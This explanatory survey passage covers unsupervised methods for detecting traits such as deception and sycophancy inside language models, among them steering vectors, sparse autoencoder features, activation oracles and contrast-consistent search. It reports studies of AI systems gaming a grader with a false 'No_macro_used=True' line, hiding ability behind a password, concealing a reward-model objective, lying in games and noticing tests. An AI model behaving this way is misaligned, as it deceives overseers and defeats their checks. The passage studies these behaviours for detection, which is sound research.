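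*Power Steering* (2026) describes a cheaper version for small pushes, whose effect is roughly linear:

Δ(Rv) ≈ R·Jv

J is the Jacobian, a table of how much each entry of the later layer's activation changes when each entry of the early layer's activation rises slightly. Suppose each activation has two entries. Raising the first early entry by 1 changes the later activation by (3, 4), which has length 5, and raising the second by 1 changes it by (−0.8, 0.6), which has length 1. These changes are at right angles, so the most effective push is (1, 0).

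For thousands of entries, singular value decomposition of J finds the directions in which a push has the most effect, whereas principal component analysis finds the directions in which the answers already vary. Decomposing J takes about 15 passes through the model for each pair of layers. Covering the layer pairs of Qwen3-8B for one prompt took about half an hour on eight GPUs.

### Choosing among the vectors

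*Power Steering* tests both methods on corrigibility, the willingness to let humans correct the model or shut it down. One test question was whether the model would consent to an update. Each unsupervised method produced 12 vectors from a single prompt, while a labelled method built one vector from 150 prompts by subtracting averages. The best unsupervised vectors changed Qwen3-14B's answers more than the labelled vector did, but at high strengths they more often left the model without a clear answer.

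The researcher used labels to choose among the 12 vectors, which qualifies the apparent advantage of searching without them. The choice depended on how far each vector moved the model between the answer marked "corrigible" and the one marked "survival", measured on the test questions themselves. Each unsupervised method therefore had 12 attempts at the test, while the labelled method had one. *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (Ayyub and Strand) reports a similar advantage across seven evaluations of risky behaviour. Both unsupervised methods steered more strongly than labelled vectors, and MELBO modestly outperformed the version that needs less compute when the model wrote out its replies.

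A long list of vectors may also produce few distinct behaviours. *Deep Causal Transcoding* presents a method that finds 512 vectors for a 7-billion-parameter model in about 30 seconds. It also cites an earlier discovery of more than 800 vectors, all at right angles to one another, that made a small Qwen model write code even when prompts were unrelated to coding. Requiring vectors to be at right angles therefore doesn't guarantee that they produce different behaviours. Other vectors concerned topics such as Minecraft and music theory. Someone still has to read the outputs, group the vectors that do the same thing and decide which ones relate to character.

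Right angles cause a second problem, because related traits such as warmth and generosity probably have overlapping directions. *Deep Causal Transcoding* addresses this by describing the change at the later layer as a sum of simple units:

Δ(Rv) ≈ Σ αᵢ σ(v·vᵢ) uᵢ

Each unit measures how far the push lies along an input direction vᵢ, passes the result through a function σ, and adds a change along an output direction uᵢ. The weight αᵢ scales the change. For example, the input direction might represent "this request is harmful" and the output direction "refuse".

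If σ is linear, the calculation reduces to singular value decomposition of J, which is guaranteed to recover the true directions only if they are at right angles. A nonlinear σ also uses information about larger pushes, which can help separate overlapping directions. An exponential σ gave the vectors that carried over best to new prompts, but there is no proof that it recovers the true directions, so it reduces the rotation problem without eliminating it.

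### Adapters trained to be different

Researchers can also disturb a model by changing its weights. Mallavarapu and Gu report that Mack and colleagues returned to the problem in 2026, using low-rank adapters learned without supervision to elicit interpretable behaviours.

In a related experiment, a researcher trained adapters for Qwen1.5-14B with the sole aim of making its output different from usual. Each of 20 runs added a small adapter to every one of the model's 48 layers and trained them to lower this loss:

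loss = −1.1 × KL(P, Q) − 0.3 × log Q(y)

P and Q are the model's probabilities for the next token without and with the adapters. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero if they are identical. The last term, in which y is a token drawn from Q, rewards the model for being confident. Without it, the model spread its probability too evenly over possible tokens and wrote gibberish, which still counted as different from its usual output.

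Suppose the original model starts its reply with "Sure" 90% of the time and "No" 10% of the time. Adapters that change nothing have a divergence of 0 and an average loss of 0.10. Adapters that swap the two probabilities have a divergence of 1.76 and an average loss of −1.84, so training favours the swap. The loss contains no trait words, but the researcher chose the prompts. Some, such as drunk friends talking at 3 a.m. and anonymous forum comments, were meant to draw the model away from its usual assistant manner.

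The researcher then checked whether a single direction could reproduce each change. To get a vector for each layer, the researcher subtracted the average activation without the adapters from the average with them. A model judge wrote six descriptions of how the adapters changed the model's replies and six of how the vectors did. The researcher matched each adapter description with a vector description, choosing the pairs to be as similar as possible overall, and averaged their similarities. The scores ranged from about 0.71 to 0.86, and the top five runs counted as linear.

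Three of those five steered the model cleanly. One made it ask follow-up questions, one made it preachy, and one made it more empathetic. For empathy and preachiness, the same judge model also compared steered and ordinary replies without being told which was which. These two vectors worked only within a limited range of strengths, beyond which the text degraded.

The other two were harder to interpret. One seemed to add a third character to conversations, but subtracting it produced alliterative, poetic text, perhaps because it combined two unrelated behaviours. The other made the model identify itself as an AI more often and didn't generalise well.

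One set of adapters made the model brash and rude on almost every prompt, but the corresponding vector didn't. Unlike a vector, which adds the same numbers whatever the input, an adapter has an effect that depends on the input. The rudeness may have required changes that varied from prompt to prompt and were lost in averaging. A method that returns only directions would have missed this obvious change in personality.

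The rude adapters also scored 0.80, close to the middle of the range, even though their vector failed to reproduce the main effect. Descriptions of any two changes in a chatbot's manner may be fairly similar. The researcher could have checked this by comparing each set of adapters with the vectors from the other 19 runs, which would have shown what score to expect by chance.

Even a successful run is weak evidence about the original model's character. A polite model can move far from its usual output by becoming rude, so this loss may favour the opposite of the model's normal traits. The adapters do show that a small change to the weights can produce the behaviour.

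### Why deceptiveness is unlikely to turn up

These searches can find behaviour that most trait lists would miss. A list of personality adjectives is unlikely to include a habit of asking follow-up questions, and a developer might not think to test for preachiness. But *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* calls MELBO's lack of supervision "a double-edged sword", because a researcher looking for a specific behaviour may not find it.

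Deceptiveness is especially easy to miss because it shows only when a prompt gives the model a reason to deceive. A request to describe a thunderstorm gives no such reason, so an honest model and a deceptive one could give much the same 30 answers. Sampling from that request again, no matter how often, would yield more axes such as vividness rather than one for deceptiveness.

The effects of disturbing a model also depend on the prompt. The method in *Power Steering* worked best on prompts with "decision forks", where the model could plausibly go either way. It found corrigibility vectors using a prompt from a set of questions about corrigibility. On code, stories and role-play, its vectors mostly changed tone and formatting, though some had unexpected effects, such as one that made Qwen3-8B refuse to write a letter from a Victorian lighthouse keeper to his daughter.

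Disturbing a model can sometimes bring out a behaviour even when its usual trigger is absent. *Deep Causal Transcoding* reports a test on a version of Deepseek-Math-7B that showed little of its mathematical ability unless it received a password. Without the password, the best vector raised the model's accuracy on a maths test from 3% to 23%, recovering about a third of the hidden performance. This is encouraging for the search for concealed behaviour, but the best vector is easy to identify here because a maths test has an answer key.

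A model's outputs can't be checked for deception unless the researcher knows what the model knows. Suppose a vector makes a model misstate what a new product can do. A judge who reads only the model's product description can't detect the lie and might call the difference "confidence". The researcher could instead write prompts that give the model information the user lacks and instructions that are easier to carry out by lying. Deception would then be much more likely to show up, but only because the researcher had already decided to look for it.

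## Sparse features and text descriptions of a model's internal activity

A search based on a handful of prompts mostly finds what those prompts bring out. Researchers can search more broadly by training a sparse autoencoder on a model's activations over a large and varied body of text. This separate network rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a learned dictionary, which may hold millions of them. If the text includes examples of lying, one of those features may represent deceit.

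### Training features without trait labels

An encoder turns the activation h into a list of feature values f, and a decoder turns the list back into an approximation of the activation, ĥ:

f = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = Df + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each feature is either off or on to some positive degree. Each column of D is one feature's direction in the space of activations. Engineers adjust E, D, b and c together to lower this loss:

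loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The squared distance is the reconstruction error, and the sum is a penalty on active features, with its weight set by λ. Engineers usually fix the length of each column of D at 1, because otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by making the feature values tiny and the columns long. Some autoencoders have no penalty and keep only the k largest values.

Suppose activations have two entries and the dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the activation (3, 4) from the horizontal and vertical features with values of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. It can also use the diagonal feature alone with a value of 5, for a penalty of 5λ, so the loss is lower with the diagonal feature. If many activations lie along that line, training tends to produce a feature for it. The dictionary then has more directions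 than an activation has entries, whereas PCA could return only two.

The autoencoder learns to reconstruct the activation itself, so nobody has to label which texts are flattering. Sparsity determines the axes, as it does in Varimax, so like Varimax the method may miss a trait that every reply shows to a moderate degree. It may also miss a concept that rarely appears in the training text.

Features are labeled after training. Each feature is at first only a numbered direction, so researchers collect the passages on which it is most active and label it with whatever those passages seem to share. Often a language model writes the label, which is then called an autolabel.

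To study a single trait, researchers must then select features for it. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), which examines how reasoning affects sycophancy, searched a public database of autolabels for "sycophantic" and took the 50 best matches in each model. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to write five prompts for each explanation it tested, then took the 50 features most active on those prompts. Mistakes in the autolabels carry over to a keyword search. The five prompts may also share a subject or tone, and some of the selected features may respond to that rather than to the explanation being tested.

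### The toxic persona feature

Researchers can also leave the naming until the end, as Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI did in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They were investigating emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered when they trained GPT-4o on code with security holes and it became malicious in conversations unrelated to code. Wang and colleagues also produced it by training on wrong answers in eight other areas, including health and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

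To find out what had changed inside the model, the team compared it before and after the bad training:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on middle-layer activations from part of GPT-4o's original training text.
2. They ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after the bad training, and calculated how much each feature's average activation rose.
3. They ranked the features by this rise, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000.
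4. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 and kept the ten that most increased misaligned answers, with a limit of 10% on incoherent ones.
5. They read the passages that activated each of the ten most strongly, with help from OpenAI's o3 model, and gave each feature a name.

The feature with the strongest steering effect ranked tenth by increase in activation. It was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters and, in chat logs, on attempts to get a model to break its rules by giving it a persona. The team named it "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them less misaligned. Six of the other nine features related to sarcasm or something close to it, such as scathing reviews and satirical bad advice, which few people would have thought to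 include in a list of dangerous traits.

Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did cause factual errors. "Misalignment", like sycophancy, seems to cover several behaviours that researchers can control separately.

Wang and colleagues could tell every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one by the rise in the toxic persona feature's activity, but they had ranked the features using nine of those misaligned models, which weakens the result. Two other results are more convincing. When the team mixed good and bad training data, misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, but the feature was already more active at 5% bad data. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems. That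 model scored 0% on the team's main misalignment test, though other tests showed more deception and sabotage of oversight.

The method still needed a definition of misalignment, prompts that elicit it and a model judge to score the answers. Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking using only the data from the training that caused the misalignment, to check how much the results depended on those prompts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100, so someone inspecting that list might have found them. Steering is harder to do without labels because someone has to decide which changes in behaviour count. The team also calls this a fairly easy case, since they already knew what was wrong and the training that caused it was short and narrow.

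*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in previously well-behaved models and returned misaligned models almost to normal. The team searched a million web documents for the features' likely origins and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The toxic persona is therefore probably a pattern for a type of character, which bad training makes the Assistant more likely to play.

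### Features labelled "deception" in models that lie

Wang and colleagues chose features by their effects and named them afterwards. Choosing features by name has worked much less well for deception. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) gave 38 models the transcript of a party game in which the model secretly leads one of two teams. When the other players demand to know its side, the model will probably lose if it tells the truth but may win if it lies. Every model lied at least once, although some had as few as two attempts.

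The team then looked up features with autolabels related to deception in a Gemma model. Those for "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" stayed inactive during most of the lies. Only one, "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B, they turned more than 100 deception-related features up or down, but none of the changes stopped the lying. The model still claimed to be a Snail when it led the Slugs. Adjusting the banana feature in the same way did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

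The autolabels may describe the wrong thing. A feature that is active on passages about betrayal represents betrayal as a subject, and the sentence "I am a Snail" isn't about betrayal. Games may also be a special case, because bluffing is part of playing and a model could represent it differently from fraud.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a more technical failure, in which an autoencoder learns exactly the right direction for a concept but leaves the feature off when the concept is present. This can happen because the encoder determines when a feature is active, while the decoder holds its direction. Perfect recovery of known directions therefore doesn't guarantee that a feature will activate when it should, and researchers have to intervene on the feature to find out whether it has any effect.

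DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the labels. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts that invited it to trade on inside information, and found that overall feature activity separated replies that made the trade from refusals. But in the version of the analysis that used labeled features, the ones that differed most concerned quantity fields, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. A reply that places an order would differ from a refusal in these ways even if the trade were legal, so the features may have detected trading rather than dishonesty. The team calls its findings preliminary.

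Sycophancy poses a similar problem, since flattering replies also tend to be polite, positive and long. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) addresses this by comparing two sets of features, one found by repeatedly rewriting texts and the other drawn at random. The first set correlated at 0.26 to 0.75 with five of seven attributes of sycophancy, and the random set at only 0.08 to 0.21. This shows that the first set tracks something relevant, but politeness could produce much of the same pattern. A stricter test would compare equally polite replies that differ in whether they give in to the user.

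### Activation oracles

Feature names and keyword searches both reduce a pattern to a few words. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in full sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on several kinds of task. In some, the oracle answered questions whose answers researchers knew from the original text. In another, which needs no human labels, it predicted the words before or after the activation's position in the text. More varied training made the oracles better at answering questions unlike those in their training.

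In one test, the team trained a model to play Taboo by hinting at the word "tree" without saying it. An oracle identified both the game and the secret word from the model's activations.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may also reach a correct answer by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activation and answering from that. If the text contains an obvious lie, an oracle that reports deception adds nothing that a reader of the text couldn't already see. The paper's proposed remedies include a better set of training conversations and using activations from several layers and tokens at once.

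The question can also mislead an oracle. Asking whether a model is being sycophantic, for example, already suggests an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles at Anthropic for *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and found that simple rewording shifted scores by as much as 10% in either direction. When asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

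### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activation

The natural language autoencoder in the same work removes the question. It replaces the list of features with a piece of text. A model called the verbalizer reads an activation h and writes a description z, and another called the reconstructor has only that description from which to rebuild the activation:

loss = ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here R(z) is the reconstructor's attempt to reproduce the activation. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns to predict activations from descriptions. During this training, nobody supplies a trait or checks whether a description is true.

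People do influence the wording, because before reinforcement learning both models learn from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote when asked to imagine what a language model would be tracking at the end of a passage. The team acknowledges that this introduces unknown biases. Some early runs without the summaries produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. In runs that started from the summaries, reinforcement learning raised the share of variation in the activations that the descriptions captured from 30–40% to 60–80%. Translating the descriptions into French or shuffling their bullet points did little harm to the reconstructions, so the two models don't seem to be using a private code.

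The descriptions revealed behaviour that someone reading only a model's output would have missed. While Claude Mythos Preview was still in training, it was given a task that prohibited macros, which are shortcuts that run a series of commands. The model used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. It did not explain why in writing, but descriptions of its activations mentioned a grader and described the line as a way to mislead it.

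In another case, a user gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum and told it to use a calculation tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which looked like deception but probably wasn't. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave the answer. The team concluded that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on it, rather than planning to deceive. They checked this with sparse autoencoder features, which also showed a precomputed answer ending in 91.

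Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that a model recognised a test, since it could then hide a bad trait until the test was over. They sampled 50 tokens from each reply and counted the reply if any description mentioned being evaluated. More than 5% of replies were counted in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the models never mentioned the test in writing. The method also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both of which were about designing evaluations. Rewriting the test prompts to look more realistic tended to lower the rate. But the method missed some obvious cases. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, it found less awareness than the model had openly expressed.

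### Invented details

The team reports a substantial rate of false statements in the descriptions, which further training didn't reduce. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The descriptions were more often right about general themes than about names or quotations, and claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

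One possible way to check a claim is to delete it and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether an individual claim was true.

All of these checks concern claims about the text, which anyone can look up. They can't test claims about a model's intentions, which matter most for finding traits, so the team uses the descriptions to form hypotheses and tests those hypotheses by other means. Each activation also needs about 500 tokens of description, which makes it impractical to describe the activation at every token of a long conversation.

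### An audit for a hidden objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested features and descriptions together on a trait the auditor had to discover for itself. Anthropic researchers had earlier built a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that was sycophantic towards its reward model, the program that scores replies during training. They first trained it on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. These ranged from harmless biases, such as favoring chocolate in recipes, to dangerous ones, such as penalizing advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and conceal this.

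The auditor was an AI agent that could question the model and use various tools. To succeed, the agent had to find that the model represented its odd habits as reward-model biases, not just list the habits.

In an earlier version of this audit, sparse features helped agents when the autoencoder's training text included the invented documents, but agents failed when it didn't. The features may therefore have mainly helped agents search for incriminating documents. In the new test, the team trained both the sparse autoencoder and the natural language autoencoder on general text. The sparse features picked out single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea of reward-model bias, and they didn't reliably raise the agent's success rate.

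Agents with the text descriptions could succeed even without access to the model's training data. Typically, an agent asked the model for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and then read a description of it as a known reward-model bias. The descriptions helped agents explain the habits they had found, but didn't help them find many more. When agents could search only the early training text, which contained the invented documents, the descriptions gave no advantage, because a search for "reward model" found the Oxford study almost at once. When agents could also search the later training data, they mostly looked there instead, and the descriptions raised their success rate.

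The verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so it had already learned about the Oxford study and may have mentioned it because of its own weights rather than the activation. This may not matter to an auditor, since either way the clue comes from something the audited model learned, but it weakens the descriptions as evidence about a particular activation. The choice of layer also mattered, as descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

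The planted trait was also unusually easy to describe, because the model was trained on documents that named and explained its biases. A model that learned to flatter users from their ratings might have no such explanation in its training data.

### Monitoring and single neurons

Anthropic now relies less on complete explanations of a model's mechanisms. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that its interpretability team has shifted towards work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so their written reasoning is less useful for catching problems. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. The team also investigates misbehaviour after it happens, which often requires working out what a model was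 "thinking" when it acted.

Other researchers have gone back to studying neurons, which can be extracted without extra training. A neuron is a unit inside a layer that computes one number and adds that number times a fixed vector to the activation. Each neuron therefore has its own direction, which also avoids the rotation problem. Researchers had mostly stopped interpreting neurons individually because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. In 2023, an OpenAI project could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons it examined, even by a generous measure.

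That view changed during 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. These figures depend on how much weak activity is counted and what qualifies as one job, and Cammarata advises against taking them too literally.

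In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron added "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates didn't mention John, so part of the earlier confusion may have come from naming neurons by their inputs alone.

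A model with readable neurons can still be hard to read. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the main part of each layer of one Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same rise. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a greater number, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. A trait spread across that many neurons could be hard to recognise even if each neuron had an obvious meaning.

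Early results for safety work are useful but modest. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons by their most activating passages, their descriptions and their effect on the output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods. Comparing each neuron before and after further training also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. This comparison may be the most promising way to find an unnamed trait because it starts with what changed, but it requires an earlier version of the model that lacks the trait.

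## Finding deception through logical consistency

Researchers may be able to detect deception without an earlier version of the model for comparison, because deception involves a mismatch between what a model represents as true and what it writes. Finding out what it represents as true is hard because a model that lies may also lie when asked, and human labels reflect what people believe, which may differ from what the model has learned. Some methods therefore rely on the rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

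### False statements, lies and deceptiveness

Suppose a chatbot writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If it learned this from bad data, it is mistaken but not lying. If it reliably answers "Canberra" when it has no reason to mislead anyone, it probably represents the Sydney claim as false. That still doesn't show a disposition to deceive, which is a lasting tendency to mislead people when there is a reason to. The chatbot may have been asked to play a confused tourist, and may be honest the rest of the time. Truthful answers don't rule out such a disposition either, since a deceptive model may tell the truth for weeks.

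Researchers who test lie detectors need a working definition of a lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) defines a lie as a statement the model believes to be false, and defines the model's belief as what it consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) measures lies against the beliefs of the default Assistant, even when the model is playing someone else, so a model that plays a flat-earther on request counts as lying. The paper uses this definition for safety reasons, since the user sees the same false claim whether or not the model is playing a role.

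### Contrast-consistent search

The best-known method based on logic is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. It has four steps:

1. Write out each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻).
2. Run both texts through the model and record the activation at the last token.
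3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation. This normalisation removes the difference between the two words, which would otherwise stand out most.
4. Train a probe, a small function that turns an activation into a probability p that the text is true, to minimise the loss below, averaged over all pairs.

loss = (p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

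Suppose the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" a probability of 0.2. The two should add up to 1 but add up to 1.1, so the first term of the loss is (0.9 − (1 − 0.2))² = 0.01. The second term is 0.2² = 0.04, which makes the loss 0.05. A useless probe that always returned 0.5 would have a loss of zero without the second term, which raises it to 0.25. To answer the question, the method averages 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which gives "Yes" a probability of 0.85.

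The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues chose the end that gave the higher accuracy, which requires knowing the correct answers, but they also describe a way to choose without them.

Across five models and ten datasets, which included film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average. That was 4 points more than the models' own zero-shot answers, given without worked examples, after these were adjusted so that each model chose both options equally often. A probe trained on the right answers reached 83.7%. A sixth model was also tested, but these averages leave it out because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

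The result most relevant to deception came from UnifiedQA. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed accurate, at 83.8%. It looks as if the model still represented the correct answers internally when it gave wrong ones, although correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so the prefix may just have disrupted its answers. The team didn't test CCS on models that were actively lying.

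### Why consistency doesn't single out truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions, not just truth, can satisfy the loss perfectly.

A probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking a property unrelated to truth, such as whether a question mentions an animal. Suppose it gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 for every question that mentions one, and does the reverse for every other question. The probabilities in each pair add up to 1, so the first term of the loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the second term is zero too. The probe therefore has the best possible loss, even though it answers "Yes" to both "Are cats mammals?" and "Are cats reptiles?"

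A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Given any trained probe, a researcher can choose any set of questions and replace p with 1 − p for both statements in each pair. In the earlier example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The first term of the loss is still 0.01, but the second would change because the original formula rewards probabilities near 0 but not near 1. Farquhar and colleagues corrected this by including 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) in the minimum, which makes the second term 0.01 before and after the swap. A researcher can therefore make a probe give any desired set of answers without changing its corrected loss.

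The theorems show that such probes exist, but a linear probe may be unable to express them, and training may not find them. The team therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. In the first, they added "Banana" to the end of half of the prompts about film reviews and "Shed" to the end of the other half. CCS then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of its probes perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

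In a more realistic version, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion of the review from a character called Alice. The probes mostly recovered Alice's opinion. Her opinion is the same in both texts of a pair, but a model can represent whether the final answer agrees with her, which changes between the two texts. Farquhar and colleagues therefore caution that the probe may detect only whether two words match, rather than what Alice believes.

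In a third experiment, the prompt did not state Alice's opinion, but its examples showed that she gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, nearly half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting points, predicted her wrong answer. Simpler methods such as PCA mostly gave the right answer.

Stricter logical constraints probably wouldn't solve this problem. A researcher could also require that "A and B" is never more probable than A, but the beliefs of a coherent character would pass that test. Representing such beliefs would help a model predict its training text, which was written by people with many different political views and superstitions.

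Much of CCS's success seems to come from pairing the statements and picking the most prominent difference between them, and logical consistency may not be what made it work. PCA on the differences between paired activations, which doesn't use the CCS loss, reached 70.1% in the original experiments. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed each half of the loss in turn on five datasets where CCS had done well. Without the consistency term, average accuracy was still between 81% and 100%. Without the other term, which pulls the probe towards directions with high variance, it fell to between 60% and 70%. CCS would therefore find a feature other than truth if that feature were the most prominent difference between the paired statements.

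### Repairs

One repair removes distractions before the search begins. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, average the two activations in each pair and sort the averages into clusters. Every pair contains one true and one false text, so the clusters shouldn't depend on which is which, but they can separate bananas from sheds. The team then normalises each cluster separately, which removes the difference between the clusters. These are the accuracies for Mistral-7B on film reviews:

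| Distraction | CCS | CCS with clustering | Probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

With PCA, clustering helped just as much against random words but hardly at all against Alice. The team also found Alice less distracting than Farquhar and colleagues did, and couldn't reproduce the company experiment on any of three models.

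A probe can still depend on the prompt after clustering. With or without clustering, CCS had an accuracy of about 0.66 on a set of common misconceptions, which rose to 0.76 when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith. Most of the gain remained when the prompt asked for care without mentioning a professor, so little of it comes from the model simulating an expert. Still, a probe that read the model's own knowledge shouldn't improve because the instructions changed.

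Schouten and Bloem replace the trained probe with a direct calculation. For each direction, they multiply the projections of the two texts in each pair and add up the products. They then choose the direction with the most negative total. Projections of 3 and −3 contribute −9, while projections of 0.1 and −0.1 are just as consistent but contribute only −0.01. The calculation returns the same answer every time, whereas the accuracy of CCS on one dataset ranged from 49% to 90% across 30 starting points.

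The calculation also ranks other directions, which can show that the pairs differ in more than one way. In a dataset about causes and effects, two directions stood out. The first tracked whether an answer described something pleasant, such as smiling at a man who cuts in line, and picked the right answer little more often than guessing would. The second picked it 70% of the time, slightly more often than the best CCS run. The researchers could see from the ranking that something was wrong with the pairs, but they had to read examples to find out what, and they needed the right answers to confirm that the second direction was better.

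Researchers still build on CCS. For example, *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) uses the same two-part loss. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) applies consistency to labels instead of activations. Its method randomly labels a few examples, then adds labels one at a time and revises any that contradict each other.

The broadest recent test of such methods, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), tried CCS, PCA and several others, and found none reliable. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when a prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, while most lost less than 5 when the prompt had extra punctuation. When the team used the methods to judge whether politicians' statements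 were factually correct, nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

Label-free methods also struggled when misbehaviour was rare. The team used them to look for malicious computer commands after training them on data in which at least 99% of the commands were safe, as they might be in a real audit. None scored above 0.75 on AUROC, a ranking measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger scored 0.87 in a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 in a smaller one. A few easy labels from an unrelated subject can therefore help more than a clever label-free objective. Combining several label-free probes, or mixing them with easy labels, helped only in some cases. Canavan and colleagues also warn that these failures can go unnoticed, because people use label-free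 methods mainly where they have no right answers to check against.

### What labelled deception probes detect

A labelled deception probe learns from replies that someone has marked as honest or deceptive, often because the prompt told the model which to be. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes two basic designs. One subtracts the average honest activation from the average deceptive one, as in the earlier sycophancy example. The other, logistic regression, adjusts a direction w and an offset b so that this formula predicts the labels as well as possible:

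P(deceptive) = σ(w·h + b)

As before, h is the activation, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

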